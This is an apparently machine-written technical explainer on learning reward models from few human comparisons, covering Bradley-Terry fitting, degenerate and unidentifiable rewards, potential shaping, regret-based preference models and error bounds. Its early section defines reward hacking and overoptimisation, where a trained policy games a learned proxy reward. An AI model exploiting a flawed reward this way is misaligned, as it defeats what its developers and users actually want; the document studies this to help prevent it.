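# Learning Rewards from Few Human Comparisons: Degenerate Solutions, Priors and Regularisers

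## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

Reward learning from human comparisons trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A person looks at two samples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses many such answers to fit a reward model, a function that gives any behaviour a score, with preferred samples scoring higher than rejected ones. The system then learns to behave in ways that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep neural networks, and companies now use it on chatbots under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

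A reward model has to score everything the system might do, but people compare only a tiny part of that. When there are few comparisons, many different score functions agree with all of them. Some would train a useful system, and others would train a useless or harmful one.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, using a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. In a game, the reward can be the score. For a robot that should scramble an egg, an engineer would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensors, and it isn't clear how. The robot could learn from human demonstrations instead, but few people can demonstrate a movement on a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own.

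A person could also watch the robot and score it out of five, but scores only work if a four means the same thing from day to day and from person to person. Comparisons need no such scale. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) say in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the format appeals because people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can also reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it.

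However, each comparison carries very little information, just one bit if ties aren't allowed. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of up to eight points, but according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, developers usually reduce the reply to a winner and a loser before training.

In robotics, the two items are short video clips of the agent, often a second or two long. With language models, they are two answers to the same prompt. Here, "comparison", "query" and "label" all mean one such question together with its reply.

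### From answers to scores

To turn choices into scores, a program needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two items, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a video clip, $r$ is the sum of the scores of the individual time steps. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap gives a more confident prediction. Only the gap matters: adding 100 to every score changes nothing.

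Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.0 and another 0.0. It predicts that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the person agrees, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the person picks the other answer, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so it is 0.27 if the person agrees and 0.73, almost three times as large, if the person disagrees.

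The formula is convenient, but real people depart from it. Lambert notes that preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern. Pukdee and colleagues worked out that in such cases, with unlimited data, the fit yields the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's actual choice probabilities. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the scores for a pair that nobody compares depend entirely on how the model generalises from other comparisons.

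### From scores to behaviour

Fitting the reward model is the first of two stages. In the second, the developer trains a policy to collect as much of the learned reward as possible. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent or language model chooses what to do. In a typical robotics pipeline, the reward model scores every time step of recorded robot movements, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the scored data. With a language model, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

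The true reward is the score that reflects what the person wants, and the proxy reward is the learned score that the policy optimises in its place. Nobody can compute the true reward outside the laboratory, so researchers substitute a known function, such as the points in a game, or a large "gold" reward model that stands in for the person. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the proxy and low on the true reward. Overoptimisation means continuing the second stage past the point where the true reward starts to fall. The results depend heavily on coverage, which is how well the compared items represent what the optimised policy will later produce.

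Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to use a reward model without training a policy. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation for that score.

When developers do train the policy, they need a measure of how far it has moved, and the usual one is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence from the starting policy:

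$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the average is over answers $y$ generated by the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If a policy began by giving two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time, its divergence from the starting policy is about 0.37 nats. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that practitioners watch this number during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Many also subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so that the policy maximises $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence from the starting policy is penalised.

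### Degenerate solutions and other failures

A degenerate solution is a reward that fits the collected comparisons but leaves behaviour undetermined or favours behaviour the person does not want. For example, a person might compare clips of a robot arm that should open a drawer. In every pair, the better clip happens to show the gripper on the handle and the worse clip does not. A reward for opening the drawer and a reward for touching the handle would both fit all the comparisons. A policy trained on the handle reward will touch the handle and stay there.

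Other faults can produce the same idle robot. The person may have clicked on the wrong clip, in which case a reward model that fits the data perfectly would reproduce the error. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Alternatively, an engineer may have written a formula that rewards closeness to the handle, without using any comparisons. The reward may also be fine but the reinforcement learning may have failed, because the arm never happened to make the movement that opens the drawer. In that last case the proxy score is low, since the policy has failed even by the standard it was trained on. If the proxy score is high and the drawer is still shut, the reward is at fault, and the next step is to check whether the labels were right.

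Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what looks like a degenerate solution on a real robot arm. A person gave five comparisons for a banana-lifting task. A reward model trained on those five alone gave sensible scores to a successful attempt, but also gave high scores to part of a failed one. The resulting policy lifted the banana in 5 of 10 trials. The researchers then labelled 2,000 more pairs automatically, by matching them to the five the person had judged, and trained a new reward model on both sets. The new policy succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. The person's labels and the learning algorithm were the same in both runs, which suggests that the reward model caused the difference, although ten trials is a small sample.

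A reward model can predict new comparisons well even though a policy optimised against it earns poor true reward. Researchers call this reward misidentification. Identifiability is the more abstract question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward, except for differences that do not matter.

### Inductive bias, prior and regulariser

If several rewards fit the answers equally well, anything else that makes training settle on one of them is an inductive bias. The length of training is an example. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that developers typically train a reward model for only one pass over its comparisons, to avoid overfitting. One pass tends to leave the model closer to where it started than ten would.

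A prior is an inductive bias that encodes which rewards are plausible before any comparisons are made. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that treats a new user as a blend of earlier users and updates the blend by Bayes' rule after each answer. Suppose there are two earlier users with equal weight, and one would choose the left-hand screen 80% of the time and the other 30%. If the new user chooses the left-hand screen, the weights become 73% and 27%. After this single answer, the system can make a usable guess about the new user's preferences for screens they have never seen.

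A regulariser is a term or constraint added to training that penalises certain rewards or policies. With a single comparison, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, so no finite gap minimises it. With an added penalty of 0.1 times the squared gap, the total is lowest at a gap of about 1.2. The KL term in the previous formula is also a regulariser, and it acts on the policy.

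The two categories overlap. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rough reward available in advance and learns a correction to it from comparisons. Its prior is that the total reward follows a bell curve around the rough one. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance, so finding the most probable reward means minimising the cross-entropy loss plus the squared size of the correction. The same penalty can also be used without any belief about rewards, simply to keep the numbers small.

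### Why comparisons are scarce

Human comparisons take time and money to collect. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare a pair of clips. Text takes longer, with *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) giving 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair. It puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so half a million pairs would cost $50,000 to $350,000. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a commercial data vendor at about $500,000, and expects teams to throw out a good part of the early batches. Asking several questions about the same pair of videos reduces the time per label, according to *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026).

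Some questions need expert judges. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives medical assistance as an example, where each label may require specialist knowledge and careful judgement. For the *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) dataset, three to five people judged each sample independently, and the organisers required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming questions.

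Money does not help when the reward should reflect one particular person, because the comparisons have to come from that person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, a shared reward model scores the two styles about equally and suits neither user. *PerSPL* (2026) describes having only a handful of examples per new user as the normal situation.

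Label budgets therefore range from five comparisons to about half a million. The table also draws on three papers not yet introduced. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) covers simulated robots trained on one task at a time. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) is about personalisation. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of a language model with nine billion parameters.

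| What the reward model covers | Comparisons | Who answered | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task on a real robot arm | 5 or 10 | a person | Luu and colleagues |
| One simulated manipulation task | 50 or 500 | a program with access to expert metrics; for two tasks also ten people, 50 comparisons each | Taranovic and colleagues |
| One new user's taste in summaries | 50, after 100 or 150 from each earlier user | individual annotators | *One Adapts to Any* |
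| A language model's answers to varied prompts | under 20,000, matching an older method with 200,000 | a large reward model in place of people | Asghari and colleagues |
| A general-purpose reward model for text | under 500,000 verified by people, tens of millions more curated automatically | fewer than 20 trained annotators, then software | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

What counts as "few" depends on the task. In simulations by Taranovic and colleagues, robots trained with 50 comparisons pressed a button in 82% of attempts, and those trained with 500 did no better. When the task was inserting a peg into a hole, going from 50 to 500 comparisons raised success from 23% to 82%. Luu and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model needs roughly 50 to 100 labels for simulated walking and hopping, and about 1,000 for simulated manipulation, before a policy trained on it matches one trained on the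 true reward.

Many of these answers did not come from people. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) observes that most robotics research on human preferences generates labels from a known reward function because human labels cost too much. These generated labels contain no errors from fatigue or misclicks, so experiments that use them probably underestimate how many comparisons a method would need from people. Scripted labels do not always make a method look better, though. On one hopping task, Luu and colleagues used human labels because scripted ones remained ineffective even in large quantities.

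## What a set of comparisons leaves undetermined

Every answer a person gives rules out some rewards. The remaining rewards depend on the comparisons, not on the algorithm that later picks one of them. With only two features, we can draw these rewards and measure how much space they take up.

### A reward as a direction

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building, and the person cares about two things: how many parcels arrive and how many minutes the robot saves. The true reward of a clip is $w_1$ times the parcels plus $w_2$ times the minutes, and the two weights are unknown. Assume for now that the person never makes a mistake. If they prefer clip P to clip Q, the weights must satisfy

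$$w \cdot \big(\phi(P) - \phi(Q)\big) > 0$$

where $\phi$ lists the two feature values of a clip. Multiplying both weights by ten changes none of the preferences, so only the direction of the arrow $(w_1, w_2)$ matters. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, therefore place the weights on a circle, or on a sphere if there are more features. Each answer draws a line through the centre and removes everything on one side of it. The overlap of the remaining half-planes is the feasible set, a construction that *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) also uses.

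| The preferred clip has | Difference | Consequence | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| one more parcel, same time | (1, 0) | $w_1 > 0$ | 180° |
| same parcels, one more minute saved | (0, 1) | $w_2 > 0$ | 90° |
| one more parcel, two fewer minutes saved | (1, −2) | $w_1 > 2w_2$ | about 26.6° |
| one parcel fewer, three more minutes saved | (−1, 3) | $w_1 < 3w_2$ | about 8.1° |

After four answers, we know that a parcel is worth between two and three minutes to this person. A reward that values it at 2.2 minutes and one that values it at 2.8 both fit all four answers. But if an extra parcel takes 2.5 minutes to fetch, the robot would skip it under the first reward and fetch it under the second.

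A new answer doesn't narrow the feasible set if earlier answers already imply it. The person has already accepted a delay of two minutes for one more parcel, so the set would stay at 8.1 degrees even if they said twenty times that one more parcel is worth a delay of one minute.

### Features that never differ or always move together

A third feature could count the scratches the robot leaves on the walls. If the robot scratches nothing in any of the clips, the third entry of every difference is zero, and $w_3$ drops out of every inequality. It could then be −100, 0 or +100. With +100, the best policy would be to scratch the walls as much as possible. More comparisons of such clips could determine, to the nearest second, how much time a parcel is worth, but they would give no information about $w_3$.

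With three features, the directions form a sphere, and the four answers leave a slice shaped like an orange segment, which runs from pole to pole, is 8.1 degrees wide and covers 2.3% of the sphere. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measure ambiguity by the volume of the feasible set, which can be close to zero even when one weight is completely free.

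Suppose instead that the third feature is the number of parcels the robot scans at the door, and that in every pair the difference in scans equals the difference in parcels. If the clips differ by $d_1$ parcels and $d_2$ minutes, the inequality becomes

$$(w_1 + w_3)\,d_1 + w_2\,d_2 > 0$$

so the answers constrain only the sum of the parcel weight and the scan weight. The weights (2.5, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2.5) and (−10, 1, 12.5) predict exactly the same answer to every such question. With (2.5, 1, 0), the robot earns its reward by delivering. With (0, 1, 2.5), it earns the same reward by scanning parcels and leaving them in a pile. With (−10, 1, 12.5), it loses reward for each delivery, so the pile is the better choice. The drawer and the handle in the earlier example are confounded in the same way.

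In general, the feature differences must span every dimension, which *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives as the usual condition for identifying a linear Bradley-Terry reward. With three features, this requires at least three pairs whose differences are linearly independent. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that randomly chosen ranked pairs eliminate wrong rewards exponentially fast, but the proof covers only rewards that some available pair could eliminate.

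Larian and colleagues found a milder version of the scratch problem in a simulated grid with lava. Touching lava had a weight of −8, by far the largest of the four in magnitude, but randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in lava contact. Many comparisons were therefore uninformative about this weight. Emergency stops gave more information per query because they clustered just before the lava. The researchers also proved that if nothing the agent can do in an environment varies a feature independently, even unlimited comparisons there leave the feature's weight ambiguous, and only a different environment can resolve the ambiguity.

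Comparison data for language models has gaps of this kind by design, because people normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Xing (2026) notes in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if comparisons link all the items into one network and some set of Bradley-Terry scores matches people's choice probabilities, those scores are unique up to a single added constant. If the items fall into groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) also warns that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar comparisons connect. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

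This particular ambiguity does no harm to the policy. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ multiplies the numerator and denominator of each answer's probability by the same number, so the policy stays the same.

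### Which ambiguities change behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ambiguities are harmless in tasks that unfold over many steps. They assumed unlimited data, so no dataset of the same kind can remove the ambiguity they found. They looked for changes to a reward that would leave people's comparisons the same. Such a change is harmless if it also leaves the best policy the same.

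In their setting, the agent receives a reward $R(s, a, s')$ when it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches state $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The table gives the main transformations. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, while in "noiseless" ones the person always picks the clip with the higher total reward.

| Change to the reward | Comparisons that cannot reveal it | Best behaviour in the same environment | Best behaviour in a new environment |
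|---|---|---|---|
| any change on steps that can never happen | all | same | can differ if those steps become possible |
| potential shaping, with equal potential at every start | full trajectories from a normal start | same | same |
| multiplying by a positive number | noiseless | same | same |
| stretching that keeps zero and the order of step rewards | noiseless, in some environments | can differ if outcomes are random | can differ |

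Potential shaping assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for moving to states with higher potential:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot's position at a drawer handle has a potential of 10, while every other position has a potential of 0. Moving to the handle gives a bonus of 9. Leaving on the next step gives a penalty of 10, which discounting reduces to 9, cancelling the bonus. Staying gives a penalty of 1 per step, and these penalties also sum to 9 after discounting. Unlike a plain reward for touching the handle, this bonus therefore gives the robot no reason to stay there. Over a full trajectory, all the bonuses and penalties cancel except for the potential of the starting state. If every starting state has the same potential, the total reward of every trajectory shifts by the same amount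 and no preference changes.

However, a short clip that ends at the handle keeps its bonus, so comparisons of short clips can expose potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert demonstrations identify a reward only up to potential shaping, however many there are. But in a grid world, Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations left a smaller feasible set than five comparisons, because each demonstration implies that the expert's choice beat many alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons left the smaller set.

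Changes that stretch the gaps between rewards but preserve their order are more dangerous, because they can change which action is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that is equally likely to win or lose, where losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe action. A person who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the agent cannot learn which action is better from their answers, however many it collects.

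A person who makes mistakes reveals more about their rewards than one who doesn't, because in the Bradley-Terry model the error rate depends on the size of the gap between the two options' rewards. Suppose the rewards in the same example were ten times smaller, with a loss of −1 and a win of either 0.9 or 1.1. The person would then choose the win over safety 71% or 75% of the time, and enough repeated comparisons would show which value was correct. On the original scale, they would choose safety by mistake about once in 8,100 comparisons or once in 60,000, so a small dataset would almost certainly contain no such mistake. Skalse and colleagues add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. With only a few dozen labels, the noiseless rows of the table are often the more realistic guide.

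### When the environment changes

A transformation of the reward can be harmless in the environment where people made their comparisons and harmful elsewhere. In a simulator where each action has a guaranteed outcome, a robot can choose to win, and it doesn't matter whether winning is worth 9 or 11. On a real floor where its wheels sometimes slip, the robot may fail, so that difference can affect whether trying to win is worth the risk.

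Moves that were impossible during training can also become possible in a new environment. If the training building has no stairs, the learned reward for driving down a staircase can be anything, and a wrong value won't affect the delivery robot's behaviour until somebody moves it to a building with stairs. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the states that can be reached in the two environments are very different, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

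They also proved a stronger result about rewards learned from demonstrations. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 0 have the same average as rewards of +100 and −100, so an expert would behave identically under both. If the probabilities change to 60% and 40%, the first pair still averages 0 but the second averages 20. They showed more generally that the average learned reward could be any number for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Comparisons of trajectories partly avoid this problem, because a person can say whether a trajectory with outcome A is better than one with outcome B.

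### The answer depends on how people compare

The discussion so far assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They show that this assumption causes problems when a task can end early and all clips have the same length. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the exit. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns −1 into +1, so the best policy is now to avoid the exit forever. But the addition raises the score of every two-step clip by 4, so the differences between clips stay the same and comparisons cannot be used to tell the two reward functions apart. In the researchers' grid worlds with an exit, reward learning based on partial return performed catastrophically without a stopgap correction, with both human and synthetic labels.

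Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of clips determine the reward of every possible step, but their theorem allows clips of any length, including a comparison between one step and no step at all. That comparison would reveal a bonus added to every step, because the bonus favours the longer clip. Real interfaces usually show two clips of equal length, so the bonus raises both totals by the same amount and goes undetected. Many researchers avoid this problem by making every episode the same length.

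Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of decisions. They define the regret of a clip as the amount of expected future reward that the agent gave up by not taking the best action at each step:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the expected total reward from state $s_t$ if the agent acts optimally, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total reward if it first takes action $a_t$ and then acts optimally. In the gamble where winning is worth 11, a person who judges by regret prefers both risky clips, including the one that lost, to the safe clip. If winning is worth 9, they prefer the safe clip. A learner can therefore infer the right action from their answers even if those answers contain no errors.

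A clip has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best in each state. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, any reward that fits them must therefore have the same optimal policies as the true reward. Partial return doesn't guarantee this when labels are noiseless, when tasks vary in length, or when clips are one step long and the discount factor is unknown.

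Knox and colleagues tested whether people compare this way by collecting preferences through Amazon Mechanical Turk for a delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted the answers better than partial return did and led to better policies. But the task had no randomness, so the experiment did not test whether people prefer a sensible gamble that lost over a timid choice that broke even. The proof also assumes exact knowledge of regret, which the learning algorithm in the experiments could only approximate.

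Xing questions a different part of the standard model, the assumption that people notice every difference equally well. Two answers might split opinion because they are equally good, or because one contains a subtle error that most readers miss. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward, $\beta$ is how much attention this pair gets, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. If $\eta$ can differ freely from pair to pair, every reward whatsoever is compatible with the data. If $\eta$ is zero but attention still varies, any reward that ranks each pair as the majority does will fit. The error rates then no longer say anything about the size of a gap, and what remains is the half-plane picture.

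Fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to such data can produce the wrong ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. About 60% of people prefer A to B, and the same share prefer A to C. But 88% prefer B to C, because the flaw in C is easy to spot next to B. The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted model ranks B first, and more data would not change that. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models, also contain circular patterns too large to be sampling noise, though this does not prove that attention causes them.

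Some of the assumptions about how people decide have to come from sources other than the comparisons, such as response times or experiments where the true reward is known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about learning from behaviour. If an algorithm infers the reward and the person's way of deciding together, with a bias towards simple combinations, some degenerate solutions always remain.

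### Is a reward of zero always a solution?

Verma and Kambhampati (2023) write in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere "will always be a solution", even with many comparisons. If that were true, no amount of feedback could rule out a reward that makes every behaviour equally good.

The claim that a reward of zero always fits comes from Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which deals with observed behaviour rather than comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches behaviour it assumes is optimal and looks for a reward that would explain it. If every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, including the one the program watched. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell responded by turning the task into an optimisation problem,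 since a useful reward should clearly separate good policies from bad ones.

Comparisons are different because the person says that one clip is better, which zero reward cannot explain because it gives both clips the same score. Zero reward predicts each answer with probability one half, so its cross-entropy loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, per label. Any reward that ranks a pair correctly gives the right answer a probability above one half, so its loss on that pair is lower. For the four answers about the delivery robot, weights of 2.5 for a parcel and 1 for a minute give an average loss of 0.34. Verma and Kambhampati use the same loss function, so their claim fails for strict preferences in their own setting.

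A reward of zero everywhere fits the comparisons in two situations. The first is when the definition of the feasible set uses "at least as good" instead of "better", as Larian and colleagues' does, because zero satisfies every such inequality. Shi and Knox exclude zero by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. The second situation is when people have no preference or their answers cancel out. For a linear reward, zero minimises the loss exactly when the feature differences between preferred and rejected clips average to zero, as they would if people split evenly on every pair.

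Verma and Kambhampati also suggest that, without a good inductive bias, fewer queries allow more degenerate solutions. This fits the delivery example, where cutting the answers from four to two widens the feasible set from 8.1 to 90 degrees. But the worrying rewards are far from zero. If the robot scans exactly as many parcels as it delivers in every clip, the weights (2.5, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2.5) and (−10, 1, 12.5) all have the same average loss of 0.34, and only the first rewards delivery.

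## How estimation error falls as comparisons are added

More comparisons can help tell two rewards apart only if the rewards predict different answers, and there are mathematical limits on how quickly comparisons can do this.

### How much one answer can reveal

A clean answer gives at most one bit of information, so it can at best halve the list of candidate rewards. Singling out one of 1,000 candidates therefore takes at least ten clean answers, because nine can distinguish only 512 cases and ten can distinguish 1,024.

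If the person answers wrongly with probability $p$, each answer carries at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At an error rate of 20%, that is about 0.28 bits, so finding the right candidate reliably takes about 36 answers. At 5%, the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the minimum is 14. In the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate depends on how close the two items are. If their scores differ by 1, people choose the worse item 27% of the time, and the minimum rises to 63.

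Real datasets need more comparisons than this minimum, which applies only if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. If 99% of the candidates predict the same answer, even a person who never makes mistakes supplies only 0.08 bits per answer on average.

The minimum also grows with the number of features. If a reward has 20 weights and each can take ten values, there are $10^{20}$ candidates, and it takes at least 67 noise-free answers to find the right one. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of bits required.

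### The error bound for linear rewards

Weights can usually take any value, so a learner can only get close to the true ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how close for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

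$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the list of true weights, $\hat\theta$ is the list that best fits the answers, $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons. $C$ does not depend on $d$ or $n$.

Because the error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Doubling the number of features requires roughly twice as many comparisons for the same error. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% adds only 3.9 to the numerator, about as much as adding four features.

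The subscript $\Sigma_D$ determines which errors count. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the features of the two items in comparison $i$, then

$$\|v\|_{\Sigma_D}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (v\cdot\Delta_i)^2$$

With $v = \hat\theta - \theta^*$, this is the average squared error in the predicted score gaps over the pairs that people compared. It is zero even for wrong weights if they predict the right gap for every compared pair. The delivery robot's reward for scanning parcels instead of delivering them therefore has a measured error of zero.

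$C$ also depends strongly on the range of the scores. In the detailed version of the bound, the error is proportional to $2 + e^{-LB} + e^{LB}$, where $L$ is the maximum length of an item's feature vector and $B$ is the maximum length of the weight vector. Raising $LB$ from 1 to 5 makes the guaranteed error 30 times larger, and offsetting this takes about 870 times as many comparisons. When one item is far better, almost everyone picks it, so their answers barely show how much better it is.

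For a language model, the features are usually the outputs of its last hidden layer, and there are often thousands of them. Taken literally, the bound would require far more than a few hundred comparisons. However, Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually occupy only a small part of the space, so the number of dimensions that matter can be much lower.

A better fitting method cannot, in general, improve on the square-root rate. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the case where each item has its own score. They proved that in the worst case no method can make the squared error, measured in the same way, fall faster than $d/n$, where $d$ is now the number of items. Numerical ratings give the same rate with a different constant, even though a number can carry more than one bit.

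Ranking several answers at once doesn't change the rate either, but each session yields more information. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, which carry at most 4.6 bits in total because some of the results follow from others. Zhu and colleagues compared fitting the probability of the whole ranking with treating the pairs as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Both methods converge on the true weights, but fitting the whole ranking makes better use of large datasets.

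### Why the choice of pairs matters

Suppose there are six answers to score and a budget of 420 comparisons. We can draw each answer as a dot and link the dots that people compare. If the answers are almost equally good, comparing one pair $m$ times estimates its score gap with a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{m}$. To estimate the gap between two answers that nobody compared directly, we add up the gaps along a chain of links, and their squared standard errors add up too. The error is smaller when several chains connect the two answers.

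| Which pairs people compare | Comparisons per pair | Standard error for the worst-measured gap | Total needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 15 pairs | 28 | 0.22 | 420 |
| one answer against each of the others | 84 | 0.31 | 840 |
| two groups of three, joined by one pair | 60 | 0.39 | 1,372 |
| neighbours in a line | 84 | 0.49 | 2,100 |

The same 420 labels can thus measure the worst gap more than twice as precisely under one design as under another. The difference grows with the number of items. Shah and colleagues proved that the total squared error of the scores scales as $d^2/n$ if people compare all pairs, or compare one item with every other. If the compared pairs form a line, or two large groups joined by a single pair, the error scales at least as fast as $d^3/n$ in the worst case. Their simulations gave the same ordering.

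Comparing every pair of 100 items would take at least 4,950 comparisons. When few comparisons are available, Shah and colleagues recommend a sparser design called an expander, in which each item has only a few links but every large group is well connected to the rest. Its estimation error scales at the same rate as when all pairs are compared.

### Margin and connectivity

Neural reward models don't give every answer a separate score, so a comparison of two answers can also improve predictions about others. Pukdee and colleagues extended the idea of a well-connected graph to cover this. Their measure, connectivity, describes how well the training pairs constrain the reward model on the pairs where it will be tested:

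$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

$P$ is the distribution of training pairs, $Q$ is the distribution of test pairs, and $\Delta_f$ is the score gap that reward model $f$ assigns to a pair. For any two reward models that training could produce, we can divide their average squared disagreement on the training pairs by that on the test pairs, and $\lambda$ is the smallest such ratio. If $\lambda = 0.01$, two models with an average squared disagreement of 1 on the training pairs could have one of 100 on the test pairs. $\lambda$ is 1 if the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, and 0 if a feature such as wall scratches varies only in the test pairs.

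The guaranteed error on the test pairs is inversely proportional to connectivity:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta_{\hat r} - \Delta_{r^*})^2\big] \lesssim \frac{1}{c\,\lambda}\left(\mathfrak{R} + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

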